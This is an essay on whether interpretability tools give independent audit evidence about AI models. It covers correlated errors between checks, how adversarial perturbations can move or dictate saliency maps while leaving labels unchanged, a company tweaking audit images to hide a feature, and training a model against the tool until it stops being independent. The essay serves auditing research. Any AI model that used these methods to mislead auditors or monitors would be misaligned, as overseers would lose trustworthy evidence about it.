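# Can Interpretability Tools Audit a Model Whose Weaknesses They Share?

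## What makes an explanation independent evidence about a model

Interpretability research studies what an AI model has learned and why it behaves as it does, whereas ordinary testing looks only at its behaviour. Its methods began as scientific tools, but developers, regulators and outside testers now also want to use them to check companies' claims that a model is safe or fair. Most of these tools compute an explanation from the model's own internal numbers, and some are copies of the model with extra training. A weakness in the model can therefore also appear in the tool, and an audit that uses the tool may pass the model for the same reason that ordinary testing did.

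### Networks, gradients and explanation methods

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph or a code for every word in a sentence. It multiplies and adds these numbers in a series of layers, with a simple nonlinear step between layers, to produce an output such as "dog, 94%" or a guess at the next word. The multipliers are called weights, and a training program adjusts millions or billions of them a little at a time until the outputs fit the examples. People design this process, but they don't set the weights by hand or choose what the model learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

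A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A researcher with access to the model can record all of them, but they are not labeled.

The *gradient* of a model $f$ at an input $x$ lists, for each number in the input, the rate at which the output would rise or fall if that number alone changed by a tiny amount. Its $i$-th entry is $\partial f/\partial x_i$. One of the oldest ways to explain an image classifier is to display these rates over the picture as a *saliency map*, which is bright where a small change to a pixel would change the output a lot and dark where it would change the output little.

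An attacker can use the same list. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, chosen to have the largest effect on the output. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Nudging each number up or down at random has effects on the output that mostly cancel. If an attacker instead nudges each number by the same amount in the direction its slope indicates, the effects add up. Assuming the slopes are equal in size and stay constant over such a small step, this moves the output about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as the random change typically does. The original picture and both altered versions can look identical to a person.

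An *explanation method*, or tool, is any procedure that takes a model, and usually an input, and returns a statement about why the model behaves as it does. The statement may be a saliency map, a list of the factors behind a refused loan, or a sentence in plain English. Black-box tools use only inputs and outputs; white-box tools also use the model's weights, gradients or activations. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it matches what drives the output, and nobody can judge that from the explanation alone. For example, a saliency map that highlights a dog's face looks right to a person whether or not the network used the face.

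### What an audit delivers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified party. It provides assurance either that the organisation's statements are accurate or that the organisation meets the standards that apply to it. The people who need this assurance, such as an insurer, a hospital buying software or a ministry, mostly cannot do the examination themselves. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) adds that an audit produces information for others to act on and guarantees nothing by itself. Any weakness in the method makes it easier for the audited company to dispute what that information means.

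Financial auditors have had longer to think about what counts as good evidence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates company auditors in the US, ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence from inside it. Under its standard *AS 1105*, auditors may use figures the company produced, but they must test whether those figures are accurate and complete, or test the controls over them. Asking the staff is never enough by itself, and auditors can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type.

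Each of these rules has a fairly direct counterpart in AI. Testing a model by questioning it resembles asking a company's staff, and it is weakest when the suspected flaw is dishonesty. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them, and concludes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that one has to look inside the model. But activations and gradients come from the model being audited, just as a company's figures come from the company. An auditor may use them if something else establishes how reliable they are. They must also add information that the model's answers leave out, which is what the benchmark *Pando* (2026) concerns.

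### When two checks make the same mistake

The value of a second check depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of models have a certain flaw, and that a check misses the flaw in 20% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 5% of those that don't.

If 100 of 1,000 models have the flaw, and the check passes 20 of those 100 and 855 of the 900 sound models, then 20 of the 875 models that pass have the flaw. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 2.3%.

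Now the auditor runs a second check with the same error rates on those 875. If it errs independently of the first, it passes 20% of the remaining 20 flawed models, or 4, and about 812 of the sound ones. The probability of a flaw after two clean results is then 4 in 816, or about 0.5%. If the two checks always err together, the second passes exactly the models that the first passed, so it adds no information and the probability stays at 2.3%.

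Most real pairs of checks lie somewhere between these cases. The figure that matters is

$$P(\text{second check misses} \mid \text{flaw present, first check missed}).$$

If the second check misses 20% of the flaws that the first missed, the misses are independent. If it misses 100%, it catches none of them. At 50%, with independent false alarms, two clean results lower the probability of a flaw to about 1.2%. These percentages apply only to models that have the flaw, which is easy to overlook. Two good checks will agree on most models because both are right, so dependence shows only in how much their mistakes overlap.

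Independent checks can also disagree in useful ways. With the same figures, if the first check finds no flaw and the second raises an alarm, the probability of a flaw is 27%, up from the auditor's initial 10%. Checks that always err together never disagree, so the auditor never gets this warning.

The effect of correlated failures grows with the number of safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

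Measurements on language models give some reason to expect a tool's errors to overlap with those of the model it audits. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that mistakes coincide more often between two models with the same developer or base architecture than between unrelated ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) documents that mistakes also become more alike as models become more capable. A tool that starts as a copy of the audited model has the same developer, the same architecture and nearly the same weights, so it would be surprising if its errors were unrelated to the model's.

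*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), the largest test so far, counts against the idea that reading a model's internals is enough to make a second check independent. The idea is plausible because two models can reach the same wrong answer by different internal routes. The paper compares 15 models with downloadable weights, in pairs, with both members of a pair judging the same claims. It sets the models' written verdicts against those of *probes*, small classifiers that read an answer off a model's activations. Both members of a pair wrongly accepted 13.3% of the false claims when judged by their written verdicts and 9.1% when judged by probes. This improvement came entirely from the probes being more accurate. Their errors overlapped at least as much as the written ones, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.25. Because the comparison is between different models,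 it does not measure how far a tool shares errors with the one model it inspects.

### Four faults

An explanation can mislead an auditor, or merely look unreliable, for any of four reasons, which call for different responses.

*Inherited fragility* means that the explanation changes under a small perturbation because the model's own computation changes, and the tool correctly shows that change. An auditor who sees this has learned something about the model, probably something bad, and would be wrong to discard the tool because of it.

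With *tool fragility*, the explanation changes even though the thing it is meant to describe has not. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) shows this in circuit discovery, a technique that picks out the part of a network responsible for some behaviour. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. He ran the same software on the model with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, and turned each resulting circuit into the kind of statement that a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of analyses. Nearly half of the analyses placed the behaviour mainly in the network's early layers, and 44% mainly in the late ones.

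Part of that 73.2% reflects disagreement about how large the circuit is. When size is held fixed and dropped from the statement, 27% of pairs still conflict about where in the network the behaviour is located. Randomly chosen circuits of the same sizes conflict in 38% of pairs, so the software detects something about the model. Mahale tested one small model on one task, and larger models may behave differently.

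An explanation has the opposite problem, *insensitivity*, if it stays the same when somebody swaps the model for a different one. In the invented example, an insensitive check passes all 100 flawed models and all 900 sound ones, so a clean result leaves the probability of a flaw at 10%.

A *shared blind spot* exists when the tool fails to report a problem because its makers built it from, or trained it on, the model that has the problem. Similarly, if someone sets a watch by a kitchen clock that is ten minutes slow, checking the clock against the watch won't reveal the error. A shared blind spot is the hardest of the four to notice, because the tool can give consistent results, respond when the model changes, and do well on every question the auditor can already answer. The surest way to expose it is to test the tool on a model with a known flaw, which is why researchers train flaws into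 test models on purpose.

It can be hard to tell whether a fragile explanation inherits its fragility from the model or gets it from the tool. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) separates the sensitivity of a model's output from the sensitivity of its explanation, and notes that either can exceed the other. For example, the output of $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ always stays within 0.01 of $x$, but its slope, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, swings between −9 and 11 over tiny distances. A tool that reports the gradient is reporting it correctly, and if the auditor wanted the local slope, the swings belong to the function. But if the auditor took the gradient to mean "how much the model relies on $x$", the answer would be very unstable even though the model's actual reliance on $x$ hardly changes. The tool's makers therefore have to say what the explanation describes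 before anyone can tell which kind of fragility is present.

### Why stability alone proves nothing

Many proposals for better explanations call for stability, meaning that similar inputs should get similar explanations. This is reasonable, since people tend to apply an explanation of one case to the next, but stability alone is a flawed test of quality. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) measures how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly. The explanation that does best on this measure is a constant one, which is uninformative because it returns the same output for every input.

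Yeh and colleagues also argue that some explanations should change when the input changes slightly, because the model itself is sensitive at that point. Smoothing out those changes can make the explanation less faithful, and a test of stability alone would favor an explanation that never changes over one that tracks the model. They therefore accept a gain in stability only when a separate measure of faithfulness does not get worse. In their experiments, a modest amount of smoothing often improved both.

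### An independent auditor with a dependent tool

Most writing on audits uses "independence" to describe the auditor's position. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when they move between companies and audit firms. At the higher levels of assurance, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. Diakopoulos would hesitate to call a product team's examination of its own product an "audit". These rules are meant to keep auditors from having a motive to find no problems.

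An auditor's independence does little to help if the tool cannot find anything. When an outside firm with no stake in the result runs a tool that the developer made from a copy of the model, its evidence still depends on the model. Conversely, a company's own safety team may test its model with data and methods that do not come from that model. The team's evidence could be excellent, but outsiders would have to trust its account of how it gathered the evidence and whether it reported everything.

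Hiring several auditors does not guarantee independent evidence either. Mahale writes that an audit "means two auditors reach the same conclusion", which is a fair minimum for anyone who has to rely on the filing, but two firms that run the same insensitive tool will agree every time. The strictest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues describe comes closer to what is needed. It calls for verification by several teams with "no shared dependencies", which they considered infeasible in January 2026. For interpretability, those dependencies would have to include the software, the data behind it and the model the tool came from.

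A tool can also lose its independence after it enters use. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the examples engineers hold back from training so they can measure what a model has learned. If developers train a model to score well on the tool, its results are no longer independent evidence about the model. Amodei thinks the same loss happens more slowly when developers repeatedly consult the tool during one production run and adjust the training in response, because each consultation leaks a little information about the test into the training.

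## Saliency maps that change when the image barely does

Image classifiers give the cleanest examples of inherited fragility, because their saliency maps come straight from the gradient and anyone can check a gradient against the model. A classifier computes a score for every class it knows and turns the scores into percentages in a last step. Let $S(x)$ be the score of the class it picks for image $x$. The *simple gradient* method takes the gradient of $S$, drops the minus signs and rescales the result so that the whole map adds up to 1:

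$$I(x)_j = \frac{|\partial S/\partial x_j|}{\sum_i |\partial S/\partial x_i|}$$

Because of the rescaling, only the relative importance of the pixels counts. If all the slopes double, the map stays the same.

Simple gradients go wrong when the score is saturated. If a photograph contains so much evidence of a dog that no small change to any pixel moves the score, all the slopes are close to zero, including those of the pixels that produced the score. *Integrated gradients* gets around this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference image $x^0$, often plain black, to the actual picture:

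$$I(x)_j = (x_j - x^0_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j}\big(x^0 + t\,(x - x^0)\big)\,dt$$

The entries add up to $S(x) - S(x^0)$, so the map divides this whole difference among the pixels. In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over 30 to 100 points on the line.

### The stress test of 2017

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, asked how far such a map can move while the picture looks the same and the label stays put. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019 and is the starting point for most later work on the subject. For each image they looked for the change $\delta$ that solves

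$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and the same predicted class.}$$

Here $D$ measures how different two maps are, for example by how much importance the top pixels lose. The first constraint means that no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$. Most of their results use $\epsilon = 8$, about 3% of the usual 0 to 255 range.

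The test used 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. A compact classifier called SqueezeNet had labelled all 512 correctly. The test covered simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes the score back through the layers according to how far each activation is from its value on a reference image.

Random noise alone, which moved every number in the picture up or down by 8, left on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000 with each of the three methods. This makes the maps look worse than they are. A thousand pixels is about 2% of a picture of this size, and a pixel drops out of the top 2% as soon as enough of its neighbours overtake it. According to an appendix to the paper, the noise changed local patches of the maps but did not substantially change their overall shape. The maps are therefore probably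 still good enough to show whether the classifier used the dog or the lawn, but not to compare individual pixels.

The perturbations found by search were far more effective at changing the saliency maps. In one picture, which the network correctly labels a trailer truck, a perturbation moved the bright area of the map from the truck to a cloud above it under all three methods. The network's labels never changed in these tests, and its confidence barely changed. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to disturb, but its maps still changed.

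Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked *influence functions*, which explain a prediction without a map. An influence function estimates how the error on a test image would change if one training example had counted slightly more, and so ranks the training examples by how much they matter to the prediction. The network was trained on 1,000 pictures and told roses from sunflowers with 97.5% accuracy. Across 200 test images, a perturbation of size 8 left an average of only two of the five most influential training images in the top five, and the influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise disrupted the influences much less. In one case, the network became more confident in its correct label of sunflower, while the most influential training images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

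### Two correct maps of one function

The effect appears even in a function of two inputs, $S = \max(x_1, x_2)$. At $(1.00,\ 0.99)$, a tiny change in $x_1$ changes the output by the same amount and a tiny change in $x_2$ does nothing, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$. Moving each input by 0.01, to $(0.99,\ 1.00)$, changes the gradient to $(0, 1)$ but leaves the output at 1.00. Both saliency maps are correct, even though they assign all of the importance to different inputs.

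Integrated gradients doesn't help here. On the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1.00,\ 0.99)$, $x_1$ is always the larger input, so the map is $(1.00,\ 0)$. For the other point, it is $(0,\ 1.00)$.

Image classifiers contain many switches of this type. Most classifiers use a nonlinear step called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs is a patchwork of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece and changes abruptly at the borders, and a network with many units has a border close to almost any image.

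Ghorbani and colleagues write that although their perturbations change the maps, this does not mean that the methods are broken. A saliency map measures how sensitive the network is at one particular input. The perturbed image is a different input, and the map correctly shows the sensitivity there, so "it's doing what it is supposed to do". They attribute the difference between the two maps to the network, which makes this inherited fragility.

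The gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ jumps where $x_1 = x_2$, but "fragile" is an odd word for the function, because its output never changes by more than the larger of the changes to its inputs. Similarly, the slope of the rippling function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ changes sharply over tiny distances while its output barely moves. When $x_1 > x_2$, the gradient of the max is $(1, 0)$. An auditor who reads this as "the model ignores $x_2$" will be wrong, even though the tool computed the gradient correctly.

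### Why large images make it worse

The general argument uses the *Hessian* $H$, the table of second derivatives of $S$. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope for pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes. For a small perturbation,

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta.$$

A linear model $S = w \cdot x$ has the gradient $w$ everywhere and a Hessian of zero, so nobody can disturb its map. Some nonlinearity is necessary. (In a ReLU network the Hessian is zero inside each piece and does not exist at the borders, so strictly the formula describes a slightly rounded version of the network. Ghorbani and colleagues used such a version to search for their perturbations and then confirmed that they worked on the original.)

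The simplest nonlinear case is a single unit, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is some curved function. The slope for every pixel then changes by the same relative amount,

$$\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\;(w\cdot\delta).$$

The fraction does not grow with the number of pixels if $w$ and $x$ have a fixed length, but $w \cdot \delta$ can. As in attacks on the label, nudges that follow the signs of the weights add up, and for an input of $d$ numbers they can move $w \cdot \delta$ up to $\sqrt{d}$ times as far as random nudges typically do. This factor is 388 for a 224-by-224 colour photograph, but only 55 for the 32-by-32 pictures in CIFAR-10, another standard collection. Ghorbani and colleagues found the maps of CIFAR-10 pictures harder to disturb, as expected from the smaller factor, though they also used a different network for those pictures.

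A single unit shows how the number of pixels magnifies a change in the slopes, but it can't explain why the bright area moves from a truck to a cloud. The paper rescales all its maps, and a rescaled map doesn't change if every slope changes by the same relative amount. Moving the bright area takes at least two units with different weights. In $S = \max(u \cdot x,\ v \cdot x)$, for example, the map depends on whichever of $u$ and $v$ has the larger product with $x$. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can shift the difference between the products by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $u - v$. This sum tends to grow with the square root of the number of pixels, so in a large image an attacker can switch the map between $u$ and $v$ even when the products are much further apart.

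### How much of the weakness is shared

Ghorbani and colleagues found that the perturbations that disturb an explanation most are often not the ones that disturb the prediction most. This suggests that explanations and predictions don't share a single vulnerability, although the paper traces the fragility of both, at least in part, to high dimension.

For a single unit, the perturbation that most changes the gradient also most changes the output. For a two-layer network, the paper shows that the two directions generally differ, assuming the weights of different hidden units are perpendicular to each other. The gradient changes fastest along the weights of one hidden unit, whereas the output changes fastest along a mixture of the weights of all of them. The paper also reports the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, does the same for influence functions, and concludes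 that the two kinds of fragility "can be orthogonal", meaning at right angles.

The max function behaves this way too. At $(1.00,\ 0.99)$, raising $x_1$ changes the output fastest but never changes the map. Lowering $x_1$ to 0.99 and raising $x_2$ to 1.00 swaps the map but leaves the output at 1.00.

The two weaknesses can occur separately. A linear classifier with many inputs is easy to fool because small changes to all of them add up, but its saliency map never changes. The max function has a stable output but an unstable map. The label's stability depends on how large the slopes are, while the map's stability depends on how quickly the slopes change as the input changes.

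The evidence therefore supports only a weak form of the claim that predictions and explanations share a vulnerability. They have some causes in common, and an attacker uses gradients against both. But the evidence does not show that they fail on the same inputs, which would make a second check useless. When a map changes while the label holds, the auditor learns that the model is close to a point where different pixels become the most influential, which testing the labels would have missed. For the same reason, a certificate that a model's labels resist small perturbations does not show that its maps do.

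The practical danger is that a company supplying the images for its own audit could alter them slightly to move the saliency map's highlighted area away from a feature it wants to hide. The model's output would not reveal the change. Auditors can avoid most of this risk by choosing their own images, but the maps would still be unstable under ordinary noise.

### Curvature, and what smoothing does

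Two years later, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that an attacker can choose the new map freely. In their best-known example, the map of a slightly altered photograph consists of the words "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each, usually making the map of one image match that of another, such as a dog's map matching a cat's. They kept the label fixed and also kept the full list of class probabilities nearly unchanged, with a median change of around one in a thousand.

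Their account of the cause is geometrical. All the images that give the same output form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who wants to keep the output constant has to move along the surface. If it is nearly flat, the gradient keeps pointing the same way. If it curves sharply, a short move turns the gradient a long way. The bound they prove, for a gradient $h$ rescaled to length 1 and two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface, is

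$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby, $d$ is the distance measured along the surface and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The number $\beta$ belongs to the *softplus*, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, a rounded version of the ReLU. A large $\beta$ gives a tight bend that is almost a corner, and a small $\beta$ gives a gentle one.

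For the max function, the points with output 1.00 form an L-shaped line with its corner at $(1, 1)$. The two example points lie on either side of the corner, 0.02 apart along the line, and the gradient turns 90 degrees between them. The curvature at a true corner is infinite, so the bound allows any change.

Dombrowski and colleagues' remedy, which follows from the formula, is to compute the map on a copy of the network in which softplus with a small $\beta$ (around 1) replaces every ReLU. The original network still makes the predictions. This restored the original maps of manipulated images, and the smoothed maps were also substantially harder to manipulate when attacked directly.

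In the example, the max function equals $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and putting a softplus in place of the ReLU gives

$$S_\beta(x) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\!\big(e^{\beta x_1} + e^{\beta x_2}\big).$$

The gradient of this function is a *softmax*, which divides a total of 1 between the inputs, giving the larger one a greater share as the sharpness $\beta$ rises. At $\beta = 10$, the map is $(0.525,\ 0.475)$ at the first point and $(0.475,\ 0.525)$ at the second. Each entry changes by 0.05 between the two points instead of 1.

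The map is much steadier, but it explains $S_\beta$ rather than $S$, the function the model computes. At both points $S_\beta$ is about 1.064, whereas the model's output is 1.00. The difference can mislead further from the corner. At $(1.0,\ 0.5)$, a sharpness of 10 gives $(0.993,\ 0.007)$, close to the true gradient, but a sharpness of 1 gives $(0.62,\ 0.38)$. That map assigns more than a third of the importance to the second input, which would have to double before the model's output changed.

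Smoothing is defensible because a smoothed map can correctly describe how the model behaves on pictures close to the original. An older technique called SmoothGrad adds random noise to the picture many times and averages the resulting gradients. For the max function, this average is the share of noisy pictures in which each input is the larger, which is a fact about the original model near that picture. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad and their own method agree for a network with one layer, if the noise has the right distribution, and observe that the maps look alike for deeper networks. Their method needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50. A smoothed map becomes misleading when a report presents it as an account of one decision, or when the smoothing is so strong that the smoothed copy of the model barely resembles the original.

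It is easy to produce steady saliency maps from a network that no longer works. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) replaced the activation functions in a trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with smooth ones. Their sensitivity score measures how far the worst perturbation they can find turns the map, from 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal. The replacement lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.00, but it also lowered the network's accuracy from 77% to 10%, which is what guessing achieves on a test with ten classes.

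Results on SmoothGrad support the same conclusion. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on small classifiers of digits, everyday objects and chest X-rays. SmoothGrad ranked second for robustness and last for fidelity, which measures whether deleting high-scoring pixels changes the output as much as the map implies. Integrated gradients was less robust but more faithful than SmoothGrad.

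The robustness measure is meant to count only the tool's own faults, so it compares maps only between similar images to which the network gives similar scores. That aim is sensible, but the measure fails on the max function. The two example points are close together and have identical outputs, but a model can reach equal outputs in different ways, so the measure would penalize the gradient for reflecting a real change in the model. Other stability scores, and certificates that a map cannot change by more than a stated amount, face the same problem.

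### Networks trained to resist attacks

If the network causes the instability, one option is to change the network. *Adversarial training* does this by searching, at every training step, for the small perturbation that most increases the network's error, then training the network to give the right label anyway. The method is meant to keep the predicted labels correct, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that, unexpectedly, the gradients of such networks also line up with edges and other features that people notice, whereas those of ordinary networks look like noise.

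*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) offers a partial explanation. For a two-class linear classifier $w \cdot x$, the distance from a picture to the nearest point where the label flips is $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|$. The same expression measures how strongly the picture aligns with the gradient, so a robust linear model must have a saliency map that resembles the picture. The link is weaker for neural networks, but it gets stronger the closer the network is to linear.

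Conversely, in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have gradients that look right to people, and this made the predicted labels harder to change with adversarial attacks. According to *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), gradients look most right to people at a moderate level of robustness, and less so as robustness increases further.

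Recent measurements confirm that the maps also become steadier. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the same classifier in several ways and attacked the maps of each version:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Sensitivity of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 |
| Penalty on large input gradients | 84% | 0.11 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 |

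Adversarial training helps, but the other changes help more. One of them is a higher learning rate, meaning larger adjustments to the weights at each step, which steers training toward solutions with less curvature and needs no extra computation. The scores vary a lot from image to image, so small gaps in the table mean little. Smooth activations also look much better when the network is trained with them than when someone swaps them in afterward, because the weights have adapted to them and the map describes the network that makes the predictions.

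These gains often did not carry over to another type of map. Networks called transformers use *attention weights* to set how much each patch of the image contributes to the processing of every other patch, and some tools display these weights as the explanation. The weights add up to 1, so if they are spread evenly, a perturbation can move only a little weight away from any one patch. If they sit almost entirely on one patch, it can move nearly all of the weight to a different one. A higher learning rate makes attention more concentrated, so it made these maps less steady.

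### Whether the steadier map is more faithful

Adversarially trained networks also have *sparser* maps, with most pixels near zero and a few bright ones, and people tend to find these maps more convincing. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason for the sparsity that is unrelated to how well the maps explain the network. If an attacker may move every pixel by $\epsilon$, the output can shift by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes. Training against this attacker in effect penalises that sum, and statisticians have long used the same penalty because it drives many entries to exactly zero. If the limit is instead on the perturbation's overall (Euclidean) length, the penalty shrinks the slopes without favouring zeros. In their experiments, training against this kind of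 attacker did not make the maps sparser.

The proof covers two-layer networks trained with a close variant of adversarial training, in the limit of very many neurons and training examples and ever weaker attacks. Tests on deeper networks agree with it. A sparse map still correctly shows the network's slopes. But its sparsity comes from the choice of attack during training, so it is not evidence that the network relies on sensible features.

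The most direct test of faithfulness comes from Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. They removed the pixels that each map ranks highest and recorded how much the classifier's accuracy suffered, so a higher score means a more faithful map. The arrows show the change from ordinary to adversarial training:

| Pictures | Accuracy | Faithfulness, simple gradients | Faithfulness, integrated gradients |
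|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.9% → 79.9% | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% → 80.5% | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% → 70.8% | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.33 → 0.40 |

The maps were steadier under random noise on all three collections, but more faithful in only three of the six comparisons. Even those three are hard to interpret because they compare different networks, and adversarial training may make a network react more strongly to missing pixels.

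Bhusal and colleagues also report that adversarial training makes maps less stable relative to the output, and propose blurring the network's intermediate layers during training to fix this. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because their measure divides the change in the map by the change in the output. Adversarial training is meant to make the output steadier, which can worsen the measure even if the map changes no more than before.

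Their study of 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision is more worrying for audits. The students saw simple-gradient maps for clothing and CIFAR-10 pictures and rated, from 1 to 5, whether the explanation made them trust the classification. The average rose from 2.02 for the ordinary networks to 3.08 for the adversarially trained ones. Yet on both datasets the faithfulness of the maps had hardly changed, and the adversarially trained networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on normal pictures. They did resist attacks far better, but a saliency map doesn't show that. The students were probably responding to how clean the maps looked.

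*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a model may have a very stable map that highlights a misleading region, because training for stability does not require the model to use the right features. If the model does use that region, the map is faithful and the auditor has found a flaw, but if it doesn't, the map's stability makes the error harder to notice. The benefits of adversarial training are even less certain outside image classification. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites evidence that it can make explanations less faithful for types of data where robust features don't match patterns that people perceive.

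Saliency maps also don't show whether a robust model is easier to understand on the inside. Elimadi tested this on GPT-2 small in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026). The task, which Mahale also used, was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Elimadi gave copies of the model the same further training on the same text, one in the ordinary way and the others with adversarial perturbations of the numbers that represent each word. All the copies still solved the task more than 99% of the time.

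The most robust copy was simpler by one common measure, the number of active features. Elimadi used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a short list of active features, and counted 1,196 features active on the task, against 1,612 in the ordinary copy. The copies also differed in the size of the circuit, the set of internal connections that carries out the task, but the difference depended on how much of the model's performance the circuit had to recover. To recover 85%, both copies needed about 1,000 of their 32,491 connections. For 90%, the ordinary copy needed 4,000 and the robust one 1,000, and for 95%, they needed 16,000 and 2,000. Below 85%, the ordinary copy's circuit was sometimes smaller.

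The advantage at 90% and 95% held for every robust copy that passed Elimadi's checks and for a second body of training text, so it is probably real for this task. But the counts come from a coarse grid, and they concern one small model and one task on which the copies were equally good. The robust copy did clearly worse on a second task, comparing years, where it scored 0.44 against 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1. The smaller circuit also belongs to the retrained model, so it doesn't help someone auditing a model already in use. A developer would have to choose adversarial training in advance and accept the loss in performance.

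## Explanations that look the same for a trained and a random network

A network's weights hold everything it has learned. If they are replaced with random numbers, the network can no longer tell a dog from a truck, so an explanation of how it tells them apart should change completely. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several widely used saliency methods this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and some of the maps stayed the same.

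### Replacing the weights layer by layer

The main test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces a trained classifier's weights with random numbers in stages. The researchers computed the saliency map of a picture, randomised the layer nearest the output, and computed the map again. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and so on until no learned weights remained. They did this with Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and with smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact, with similar results.

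They compared each new map with the original by ranking the pixels in both by score and calculating how well the rankings agreed, once keeping the minus signs and once ignoring them. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look.

| Method | What it computes | After randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | The slope of the score for each pixel | Changes |
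| GradCAM | Activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their effect on the score | Changes |
| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at every ReLU on the way back | Stays the same |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | Stays the same |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Slopes multiplied by pixel values | Looks similar, but the signs change |

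The last row is the easiest to misread. In the integrated-gradients map of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But when the pixels were ranked by their signed values, agreement with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. An analyst who looks only at each pixel's brightness would miss this change.

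Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a shoe might carry the label "coat". The networks memorised more than 95% of the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Gradient and GradCAM maps for these networks looked different from those for networks trained on the true labels. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and integrated gradients still showed the digit's shape. The same test would apply to a medical model. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the model is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

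### How a map becomes a drawing of the picture

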